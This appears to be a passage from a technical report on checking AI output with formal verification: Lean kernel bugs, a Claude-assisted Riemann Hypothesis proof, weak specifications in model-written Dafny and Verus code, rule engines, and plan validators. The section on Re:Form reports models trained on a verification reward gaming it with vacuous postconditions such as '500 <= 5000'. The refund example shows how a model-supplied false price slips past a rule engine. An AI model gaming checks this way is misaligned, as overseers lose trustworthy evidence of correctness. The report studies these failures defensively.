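Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He asks why Lean's kernel has to do so much. He doesn't claim that Isabelle is immune to soundness bugs, which people have found in it and in many other proof assistants.

HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long and contains no special rules for inductive types or recursive functions. Ordinary code outside the kernel constructs these types and functions from simpler notions, and the kernel checks each step. If that code has a bug like the one in Lean, the construction fails, because the code cannot create a theorem itself. In Lean, the equivalent code is part of the kernel, so a missing check can produce a false theorem.

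Lean's history fits this criticism. *Lean4Lean* (2024) says that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. It also says that soundness bugs came in when Lean 4 added three features to the kernel for performance. These are arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types, and built-in projections, which extract a component of a structure. Kumar's disproof exploited bugs in two of these features, nested types in the official kernel and projections in nanoda. At least four of the twelve changes in August also concern inductive types.

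These figures are only suggestive. The developers probably examined inductive types more closely after July, so they would have found more problems there. Lean 3's clean record also dates from before models could search for kernel bugs, so Lean 3 may have had bugs that nobody reported.

Keeping these features in the kernel has advantages. Lean and Rocq users want to run the functions they define, sometimes as part of a proof, and a kernel with built-in recursive functions can evaluate them directly. Functions are much harder to run when code outside the kernel builds them from simple logical notions. Lean also keeps proof objects, so a second kernel can check its work, whereas a bug in a small LCF kernel might go unnoticed because there is no proof object to recheck. However, a larger kernel is harder to rewrite from scratch. That may be why lean4lean's developers ported the part that turned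 out to be faulty. If so, the kernel's size weakened both protections.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he believed was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and states that, apart from a known set of exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge published about 17 million lines of machine-checkable Lean code with a four-page note.

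Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge as writing, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He expects much of it to prove unnecessary. Untidy code doesn't stop a kernel from checking the proof, since a redundant step is still a valid step. At 17 million lines, though, the code would be too long for people to read even if it were tidy.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement certifying the hypothesis's formal statement and its proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the joint statement. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they checked that the problem was formulated correctly, the code compiled, the theorem in the code was the intended one, and its proof was valid.

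The formulation was less of a worry than it might have been, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis. Alpöge's theorem uses exactly that definition, and two separate comparison tools confirmed the match, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Nobody had written or altered the specification to suit this proof. (Whether such a definition means what mathematicians intend is a separate problem, which no kernel can settle.)

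The same article describes a public log by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. All 175,187 modules, the files that make up the library, compiled and passed a replay through Lean's kernel. The five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, so their proofs don't rely on `sorry` or on compiled code. The theorems cover the original hypothesis and a generalized version for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes close relatives of the zeta function. They don't cover the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

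Several kernels then examined the proof. The table combines Sutherland's log, as of November 22, with the joint statement.

| Kernel | Relation to the official kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official Lean kernel | – | Accepted every module; a replay of the complete export was still running |
| nanoda | Separate implementation in Rust | Accepted the complete export |
| lean4lean | Partly a port | Accepted every module |
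| con-leche | Comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof | Accepted the complete export |
| con-ron | Also comes with such a proof | Listed in the joint statement among the checkers used |

The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) describes the replay as unfinished and states that none of the completed checks had found an error. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the kernels worked on an inert export, so any hostile code in the source files could not affect them.

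Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Dozens of people rebuilt the library, which guards against a corrupted download or a faulty computer, but every rebuild would have repeated any mistake in the official kernel. Lean4lean adds protection mainly where its developers wrote their own code. Nanoda adds more, although an old version of it had wrongly accepted the Collatz disproof four months earlier.

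Con-leche and con-ron rely on a proof about the kernel, which covers every possible input, whereas testing shows only that a kernel rejects the bad proofs someone tried. If the proof about the kernel is right, it rules out missing checks of the kind that Kumar exploited. We still have to trust the program that checked that proof and the compiler that translated the kernel into executable code.

Such a proof also can't show that Lean's logic is consistent without assuming something stronger, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency. *Lean4Lean* cites a 2019 result by Mario Carneiro that proves an earlier version of Lean consistent. The proof assumes ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and the existence of some large infinite sets that can't be proved to exist from ZFC alone. Few mathematicians would consider an inconsistency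 in Lean's logic the most likely source of an error in Alpöge's proof.

For the Collatz episode to happen again, the official kernel, nanoda and a kernel with a correctness proof would all have to accept the same invalid proof. That is far less likely than two ordinary kernels accepting one, when one of them is out of date. The evidence that the theorem follows from Mathlib's definitions is therefore very strong, even though the author works for the company whose model helped find the proof.

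Mathematicians also want to understand the argument, which the kernels can't help with. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to the methods, but there is no complete account for human readers yet. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

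The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and on November 22 its website still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. By December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that any award would have to wait until formal verification was complete.

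## Whether a formal specification says what was wanted

The kernels that checked Alpöge's proof could use Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. Most programs have no existing definition of what they should do, so someone has to write a specification. In many pipelines, the model that writes the program also writes the specification. A proof can then show that the program meets the specification for every possible input without showing that the specification matches the request.

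### From conditions to a solver

A *program verifier* checks a program against conditions written alongside the code. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. A *precondition*, marked with `requires` in Dafny, is a condition the program may assume its input meets. A *postcondition*, marked with `ensures`, is a condition the result must meet. The verifier turns the program and its conditions into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to a solver, usually Z3. The solver searches for values that would make each formula false. If it proves there are none, the program has met that obligation.

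Suppose a user wants a program that returns the largest number in a list. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this task to show how a proof can succeed for a useless program. A simplified version of their example looks like this:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The program always returns 0, so the solver has to show that if the list isn't empty, then 0 ≥ 0. This is true for every list, so Dafny accepts the program, even though it returns 0 for [5, 3, 7], where the largest number is 7. The postcondition is also too strict. Dafny would reject a correct program because the largest number in [−2, −5] is −2, which is less than 0.

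A better specification replaces the postcondition with two others:

```
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= m
  ensures m in nums
```

For [5, 3, 7], the first line alone would permit 100 and the second alone would permit 3, but together they permit only 7. Dafny now rejects the one-line program because [5, 3, 7] makes the formula false.

A correct program needs a loop, and the solver can't follow a loop through an unknown number of rounds, so whoever writes the program must supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before every round. Here it could be "m is the largest of the first i numbers". The solver checks that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. Dafny rejects a correct program if the invariant is missing or too weak. The solver can also run out of time.

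A bad precondition does its damage more quietly. No input satisfies `requires false`, so every program meets a specification that contains it.

Dafny also checks automatically that a program never reads past the end of a list or divides by zero, and that its loops end. A program without any postcondition still has to pass these checks, so Dafny can verify a program even when nobody has stated what it should return.

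### Accepted by Dafny without a postcondition

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this happens. They rebuilt a published pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code, the verifier checks it, and Dafny compiles it to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in HumanEval and two other collections. A small script then checked whether each program that Dafny accepted had any postconditions, and whether at least one of them tied the proof to a separate specification file by referring to a predicate or function defined there.

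| Problem collection | Accepted by Dafny | Has any postcondition (share of accepted) | Refers to the separate specification (share of accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of this. Its example lists expected results for particular inputs but has no postcondition. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore fault the reported number rather than the pipeline, which was not designed to prove more.

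For most of these programs, then, acceptance by Dafny means about as much as acceptance by a very strict compiler. This fits their test results, since at least 355 (22%) of the 1,625 HumanEval programs that Dafny accepted failed the extended tests from EvalPlus.

According to the paper, the 1.9% figure is easy to misread. A specification can be complete without referring to the separate file. For a function that doubles a number, `ensures r == 2 * x` is complete, but it fails the check because it uses no name from that file. A predicate defined in that file passes even if it is always true. The second column of percentages is safer to quote, because a program with no postcondition can't have a proof of what it returns.

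The same paper describes a second pipeline, VCG, which its authors built. VCG releases a component as verified only if its postconditions refer to the specification. They used it to produce Rust programs for two collections and ran hidden tests on the programs whose components had all been verified. On MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%), and on contest problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%). A weak specification is an obvious possible cause, but the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code around the program or a faulty test could also be responsible. The study doesn't separate these causes.

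On VeriContest, 1,316 programs had passed both verification and their hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues put these through a stricter evaluation, which also checks the precondition and runs the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 (40.7%) passed. Most of the rest were presumably working programs with faulty specifications. Anyone who used such a specification to check later versions of the program could be misled.

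### Weak specifications and empty ones

In *Re:Form* (2025), Yan, Che and colleagues trained small Qwen models to add specifications to existing Dafny code. Their results suggest that a text search for conditions such as `ensures true`, though easy, would miss most inadequate specifications.

When the training reward depended only on syntax and whether the program verified, the models learned to write conditions that were easy to prove. One program had the postconditions `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`. Another was supposed to find the letter p in a square grid and return its row and column. Its postcondition required only that both numbers lie between −1 and the size of the grid, so any cell satisfied it. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, 92.6% of outputs verified, but only 37.3% had a specification at least as strong as the reference. Adding a reward for strong specifications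 lowered the first figure to 85.9% and raised the second to 55.3%.

Yan and colleagues then examined 115 failures of a smaller model that they had trained with the additional reward. Sixty of the specifications were too weak, 51 contained something the verifier couldn't prove, and only four were trivial. The training had penalised trivial specifications, so this count doesn't show that they are rare in general. In Vempaty and colleagues' first pipeline, where nothing rewarded a strong specification, most programs had no postcondition. Penalising empty specifications seems to leave ones that look reasonable but omit something.

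Specifications can also be weak when the model doesn't write them. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write code with a proof that it met the specification. They coined "vericoding" as a contrast to "vibe coding", which starts from an informal request. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks.

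People then inspected five random successes for each language and source, roughly 120 in all. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language or from documentation. So in about a quarter of the cases, a valid proof established something other than what the task's source intended. Some of the weak specifications came from the original human-written collections. When a specification allowed a trivial solution, models sometimes gave one, which Bursuc and colleagues consider correct behavior. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and gives every source equal weight.

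### Running a specification on good and bad cases

A specification can itself be tested. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave models 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and asked them to write only the preconditions and postconditions. They then ran each specification on four kinds of case. The paper illustrates these with the task of finding the first position of a number k in a sorted list, counting from zero, and returning −1 if k is absent.

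| Kind of case | Example | The specification should | A faulty specification that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | accept | Requires every number to be larger than the one before |
| Invalid input | [3, 2, 3] | reject | Checks only the length of the list |
| Correct output | −1 for k = 24 in the first list | accept | Permits only positions where k occurs |
| Wrong output | 3 for k = 20 in the first list | reject | Permits any position where k occurs |

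Verus conditions are logical statements that a computer can't normally run. The evaluation therefore uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If Verus can prove neither, another program translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. This works only for conditions with a limited range, such as "for every position in the list", because no program can try every integer.

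Realistic wrong outputs are hard to invent, but Codeforces is a source of them. Its contestants can "hack" one another's solutions by submitting inputs that make those solutions fail. When a hack succeeds, the failing program's answer is a wrong output that looked plausible to someone.

A specification counted as correct only if it accepted every good case and rejected every bad one. Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer models may well do better. If the test had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, so nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted every good case but also at least one bad one.

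A model may write a faulty specification for a problem it can solve. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had exactly one correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. They also asked the model to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were faulty.

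As with any test suite, a specification can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about a case that nobody included. Even so, they are probably the most practical check on a specification, because a user who can't read formal logic can often tell that 0 is the wrong answer for [5, 3, 7].

### Comparing two specifications

If a trusted reference specification exists, a solver can compare it with the generated one on all inputs at once. Let P and Q be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the generated ones. Yan and colleagues count the generated specification as at least as strong if the verifier can prove both

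P ⇒ P′ and P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q).

The first formula means that the generated specification accepts every input the reference accepts. The second means that, on those inputs, the generated specification permits no output that the reference forbids. In the largest-number example, Q′ is "m is at least 0" and Q is "m is the largest number in the list". The list [5, 3, 7] with m = 0 satisfies Q′ but violates Q, so the comparison shows that the postcondition Q′ is too weak. Proving the reverse implications as well would show that the two specifications are equivalent.

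A single verdict doesn't show how much a specification leaves out, so some researchers compute a score. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), Qian, Dong and colleagues collected 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python and wrote a list of obligations for each. A solver determines what share of these obligations a generated specification covers. Four models each wrote a specification and then a program to match it. On average, 71.0% of the programs verified, but only 44.1% verified against a specification that covered every obligation. The gap was widest in C, where specifications also have to state which memory the program may change. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 100 C programs, 73 verified, and 30 of those had complete specifications.

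The score doesn't rule out conditions that are too restrictive, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. They count a required precondition as covered if it implies at least some of the generated preconditions, whatever the others are. A specification could therefore cover every obligation, add `requires false`, and let any program verify. An implication check on the whole precondition, like the first formula above, would catch this.

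The larger difficulty is finding a reference specification to compare against. Researchers can write one for a benchmark, but a team that already had a good specification for its program wouldn't need a model to write one. Comparison is therefore more useful for measuring models in advance than for checking everyday work.

### Freezing the specification and reading it

When a proof fails, a model can repair the program or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Freezing the specification before the model starts writing the program removes the second option. Qian and colleagues did this in all their experiments, letting the models change the code and the loop invariants but not the preconditions or postconditions.

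Freezing a specification also preserves any mistakes in it. With DeepSeek V3.2 on the C tasks, feedback from the verifier raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also had complete specifications rose only from 8 to 11. Most of the added effort went into proving that programs met incomplete specifications.

Having models list the requirements before formalising them helped somewhat. Average coverage rose from 71.6% to 77.6%, but the share of programs that verified fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, probably because fuller specifications are harder to prove. Kimi-K2.7-Code's verified Rust programs dropped from 91 to 60. Slightly more programs both verified and had complete specifications, but a team that tracked only the verification rate would have concluded that the change made things worse.

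The natural time for a person to review a specification is just before it is frozen. Reading a few conditions can take less time than reading a whole program, but gaps in them are hard to see. For example, after training with the additional reward, Yan and colleagues' model wrote two postconditions for the task of finding a p in a grid. Under the first, if both returned numbers are −1, the grid contains no p. Under the second, if neither number is −1, they give a square that contains a p. The paper describes these conditions as strictly stronger than the reference specification, but as printed they also permit the answer (−1, 3), because neither applies when only one of the numbers is −1.

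Each condition is sensible on its own, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will probably approve both. Looking for wrong answers that the whole specification would permit works better, and a solver or a set of bad cases can help. Writing specifications by hand avoids the model's mistakes but is slow. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 beginner-level programs.

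### Formalising informal mathematics

A mathematician who wants a machine-checked proof has to translate an informal statement into a formal one, and small differences in meaning can change the theorem. For example, the claim that (a − b) + b = a for all whole numbers is true if it is translated using integers, which include negative numbers, but false if it is translated using Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero. In that case 3 − 5 is 0, so (3 − 5) + 5 is 5 instead of 3.

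People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A translation that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If its assumptions contradict each other, for example because they require n to be both even and odd, any conclusion follows. This is the mathematical counterpart of `requires false`, and trying to prove a contradiction from the assumptions alone can reveal it. Proving a few known special cases from the formal statement is another useful test.

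Agarwal and colleagues' best result, 77.8%, is for translating informal statements of programming problems into formal ones. It doesn't carry over directly to theorems, because an open conjecture doesn't come with outputs known to be right or wrong, as a contest problem does.

### Faults outside the proof's boundary

A good specification covers only the code someone has applied it to. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. Two functions that leave the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it doesn't by itself establish that lean-zip compresses anything. Other proofs cover parts of the compression format and its checksums.

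The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and told Claude to look for vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105 million executions in total. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they found two faults that the proofs didn't cover.

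One fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had stated any theorem. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file. If the header of a 156-byte archive gives a size of several exabytes, lean-zip tries to reserve that much memory and crashes. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the stated size against the actual size of the archive. A specification for the archive reader might have exposed the fault, if someone had thought to cover false sizes.

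The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every compiled Lean program depends. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculates the sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes. It may then read far more data into that space, overwriting adjacent memory. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

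The kernel bugs behind the false Collatz disproof allowed Lean to accept false theorems. The runtime bug leaves lean-zip's theorems true, but the compiled program can behave differently from the functions the theorems describe. Anyone who relies on the program has to trust the runtime as well as the compiler.

The lack of memory errors in 105 million runs is impressive, but the theorems may be only partly responsible, because Lean's type system prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs. The reported findings also concern crashes and memory errors, not wrong output, so they are only indirect evidence about the compression theorem. The post compares its result with a 2011 study that found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a C compiler, but none in its verified optimisation stages.

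## Rule engines and plan validators

A proof or a test suite usually checks a program before anyone relies on it. An agent that can issue refunds, delete files or move a robot arm also needs a check on each action before it takes effect. A *rule engine* checks an action by comparing facts about it with written rules. A *plan validator* checks a whole sequence of actions in much the same way.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

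Suppose a shop lets an agent refund orders that cost at most $200 and arrived no more than 30 days ago. To request a refund, the model writes a tool call with the order number, and a schema validator can check the call's form. The shop's software then looks up the order's price and delivery date. The rule engine checks them against the two conditions and returns "permit" or "deny". The payment system issues the refund only if the engine returns "permit".

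Order 4471 is a $480 camera that arrived 12 days ago. If the software reads the price from the shop's own database, the engine finds that 480 ≤ 200 is false and denies the refund.

Now suppose the tool call also has a price field, and the model fills it in with the $180 that the customer claims the camera cost. The engine evaluates 180 ≤ 200 and 12 ≤ 30 and permits the refund. The payment system looks up the order and pays out $480. The engine applied a correct rule correctly, but the price it was given was false, and nothing in its log looks suspicious.

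The shop can prevent this by always taking the price from the database. It could also make the payment system pay exactly the amount the engine checked. The customer would then get $180, and the limit would at least apply to the money that leaves the shop's account.

Even with a trusted database, the model chooses the order number. If it writes 4417 instead of 4471, the engine receives accurate data about the wrong order. The software can catch many such errors by checking that the order belongs to the customer who is logged in. The rule also covers only one request at a time, so an agent can refund forty orders of $199 without breaking it. To limit the combined amount, the shop needs another rule and a running total of the agent's refunds.

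### Cedar, a language for policies

Developers can write such rules in ordinary code, but a separate policy language makes them easier to read and analyse. In Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services, a policy states who may do what to which target under what conditions. The shop's rule could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when {
  resource.price <= 200 &&
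  context.daysSinceDelivery <= 30
};
```

Here `resource` is the order, and `context` holds facts that the shop's software supplies with the request. Cedar denies every request that no `permit` policy covers, and an applicable `forbid` policy overrides any `permit` policy.

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error during evaluation. Ignoring a `permit` policy causes, at worst, an unnecessary denial. But suppose a `forbid` policy blocks refunds on orders with a fraud score above 80, and one order has no fraud score. The comparison produces an error, Cedar ignores the `forbid` policy, and the refund goes through if a `permit` policy covers it. Cedar's validator can find many such mistakes before a policy goes into use.

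Cedar can also translate policies into formulas for a solver, which can compare two versions of a policy on all possible requests. If someone changes `<= 200` to `< 200`, the solver finds a request that the two versions treat differently, such as an order of exactly $200. The shop still has to decide which version it wants.

*Cedar* (2024) describes how Amazon's engineers modelled Cedar in Lean and proved properties of the design. The engine that customers run is a separate program in Rust, so the proofs don't cover it directly. The engineers use differential testing on random inputs to check that the engine and the model agree. The paper also reports that Cedar is much faster than two open-source alternatives, OpenFGA and Rego, but this is the developers' own comparison.

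### AgentSpec and rules at run time

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language designed for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation.

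The rule should protect the user if the agent picks another Bob, such as a new colleague. It stops that transfer if the check identifies family members by comparing the account number with a list, but not if it compares only first names.

A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have a language model reconsider the step. In the last case, the engine triggers the review but a model evaluates the step, so the check is only partly mechanical.

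Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in ten categories of tasks for simulated robots, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios they tested. It added only milliseconds of delay. These are the developers' own figures for known hazards. They show that the engine enforces its rules quickly and reliably, but give little idea of how often those rules would cover a hazard nobody had anticipated.

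Some run-time systems alter an unsafe action instead of rejecting it, for example by slowing a robot as it approaches a person. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) calls these systems filters and points out that a filter blocks only the violations that its model of the world can predict.

### Checking sentences with a solver

A chatbot can break a policy just by what it says, for instance by promising a refund that the shop won't pay. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock service, test such statements with a solver. A language model first turns a policy document into variables and logical rules, which the customer can review and edit. When the chatbot answers a question, a model then translates the conversation into premises and a claim.

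A claim is valid if the rules, the premises and the claim's negation can't all be true, because the claim then follows from the rules and premises. It is invalid if the rules, the premises and the claim can't all be true. If neither holds, the rules and premises don't determine whether the claim is true.

Suppose R states that an order is refundable exactly when it meets the shop's two conditions, and the chatbot promises a refund because the camera arrived 12 days ago. If the conversation doesn't include a price, the solver can neither confirm nor refute the promise. The solver finds the promise invalid if the conversation gives the true price of $480, but valid if it gives only the customer's false price of $180. It checks the promise against the premises it is given and cannot detect that one of them, such as the price, is false.

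If the premises contradict each other or the rules, any claim follows, just as any program meets a specification with `requires false`. Amazon's feature has a separate result for this case.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the feature, which is a best-case figure. A team can test the feature on statements about its own policy whose correct verdicts are already known, and count the false passes, false rejects and undecided cases.

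### When a model translates the prose

In all these systems, a person or a program has to translate prose into rules and facts before the engine can run. Language models increasingly do this translation, which is the main way a rule engine loses its independence, because the engine applies any mistakes in the translation.

A model can misread the policy. It might encode "within 30 days of delivery" as within 30 days of purchase, and the engine would then refuse refunds to customers whose parcels arrived late. A model can also misread the facts of a case. If a customer writes that the camera came "about a month ago", the model may enter 30 days, and the engine would permit the refund even though the carrier's records show 41 days.

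A mistake in a rule affects every request until someone notices, but a person can review the rule once and test it on known cases. Nobody reads the thousands of facts that the model translates in a busy system, though a mistake in one usually affects only a single request. It is therefore safer to take facts from databases wherever possible and use the model only for those that exist nowhere else.

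Wang and colleagues tested how well a model writes rules by having OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. For the simulated robots, 95.56% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards. The other 29% were presumably missed because of faults in the rules, since the engine missed no hazards in such tasks when it enforced the developers' own rules. The o1 rules also caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Newer models may write better rules, but confirming that would require the same measurements.

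Comparing two models' translations catches mistakes that only one model makes but misses misreadings they share, as with the circle mistake in the missile programs. Having the model that wrote an answer also extract the facts from it is especially risky.

### Checking a whole plan

Rules that check single steps can accept every step of a solution that is wrong as a whole. In a small pilot study, *VReAct* (2026), an agent divided questions into subtasks, and rule-based gates checked the answer to each subtask. On one question, every answer was present, had the right type and was supported by the sources, but the agent combined them incorrectly, which none of the gates could detect.

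Plan validators check how the steps of a plan fit together. They work on plans written in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A *domain model* lists the possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true afterwards. A problem file adds the starting state and the goal.

In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, a robot hand stacks blocks. Say block A is on block B, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. A model might propose:

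1. Pick up B.
2. Stack B on A.

Picking up a block requires that the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. A is on top of B, so the plan fails at step 1. A valid plan takes A off B, puts A on the table, picks up B and stacks it on A.

More formally, let s₀ be the starting state, a₁ to a_T the actions, and γ the function that gives the state after an action. The validator computes

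s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) for t = 1, …, T.

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true in the state immediately before it and the final state satisfies the goal. VAL, the standard validator for PDDL, checks both conditions. If a plan is invalid, VAL also identifies the first action whose preconditions fail, according to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026).

### LLM-Modulo

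Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves, but are good at suggesting candidates. They proposed *LLM-Modulo*, a framework in which a model suggests a plan and critics examine it. Hard critics, such as VAL, check correctness, while soft critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback can be a rejection, one error or a list of all errors. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

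The framework's soundness comes entirely from the hard critics. A robot that acts only on approved plans never executes invalid plans, however many the model generates. Completeness, the ability to find a plan whenever one exists, depends on the model, because the loop ends without a plan if the model never generates a valid one.

"Valid" here means consistent with the domain model. If the domain model omits the rule that a gripper can hold only one ball, VAL accepts a plan in which it holds two. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest using language models to help write domain models, with human experts correcting the result once per domain. The guarantee then depends on the quality of that review.

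They also let models convert plans into the format that a critic needs. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o-mini to translate o1's plans into PDDL when o1 didn't keep to the requested format. If the translator drops or repairs a step, VAL checks a plan that o1 didn't write, which can distort a benchmark score. A working system remains safe as long as it executes the translated plan, because that plan passed the check. It loses the guarantee if it executes the original, as the shop did when it paid a different amount from the one it had checked.

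In the early experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from the plan validator VAL, models solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. The feedback helped less in Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same puzzle with misleading names. The success rate there reached about 10%.

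Valmeekam and colleagues tested a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Alone, it solved 97.8% of 600 small Blocksworld problems but only 24% of 110 harder ones, which needed at least 20 steps. In a loop with a sound verifier, it solved 98.2% of the harder set, although some of the gain may come from having more attempts. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the loop raised its success rate from 12.7% to 43.6%. Running the harder Blocksworld set cost $52 without the loop and $139 with it. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the small problems in about 0.12 seconds each.

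A validator cannot show that a problem has no solution, because even after it rejects a thousand plans, the next one might work. Valmeekam and colleagues changed 100 Blocksworld problems to make their goals impossible. o1-preview correctly identified 27 of them as unsolvable but wrote full plans for another 54. Proving that no plan exists requires a separate program that reasons about all reachable states.

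### How well models plan now

The best language models can now plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. This university study has since been updated with newer models. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than a thousand steps. The models used no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan.

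| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The random names test whether a model relies on familiar words. Gemini still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so its training data may have helped there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with the original ones. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and one processor core per problem, far less computing power than the models used.

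Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, nearly a third. A system that executes a model's plans therefore still needs a validator, even if the model outperforms conventional planners overall.

### Can models check their own plans?

Kambhampati and colleagues based their claim about self-checking partly on experiments in which GPT-4 attempted *graph colouring*, the task of colouring points so that no two connected points share a colour. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own solutions lowered its success rate, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones.

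Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied with *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), in which Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own plans much as VAL does. The prompt told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check them and write down the resulting state. With a majority vote among five checks, the success rate on small Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. Feedback from a real validator raised it to 91.5%.

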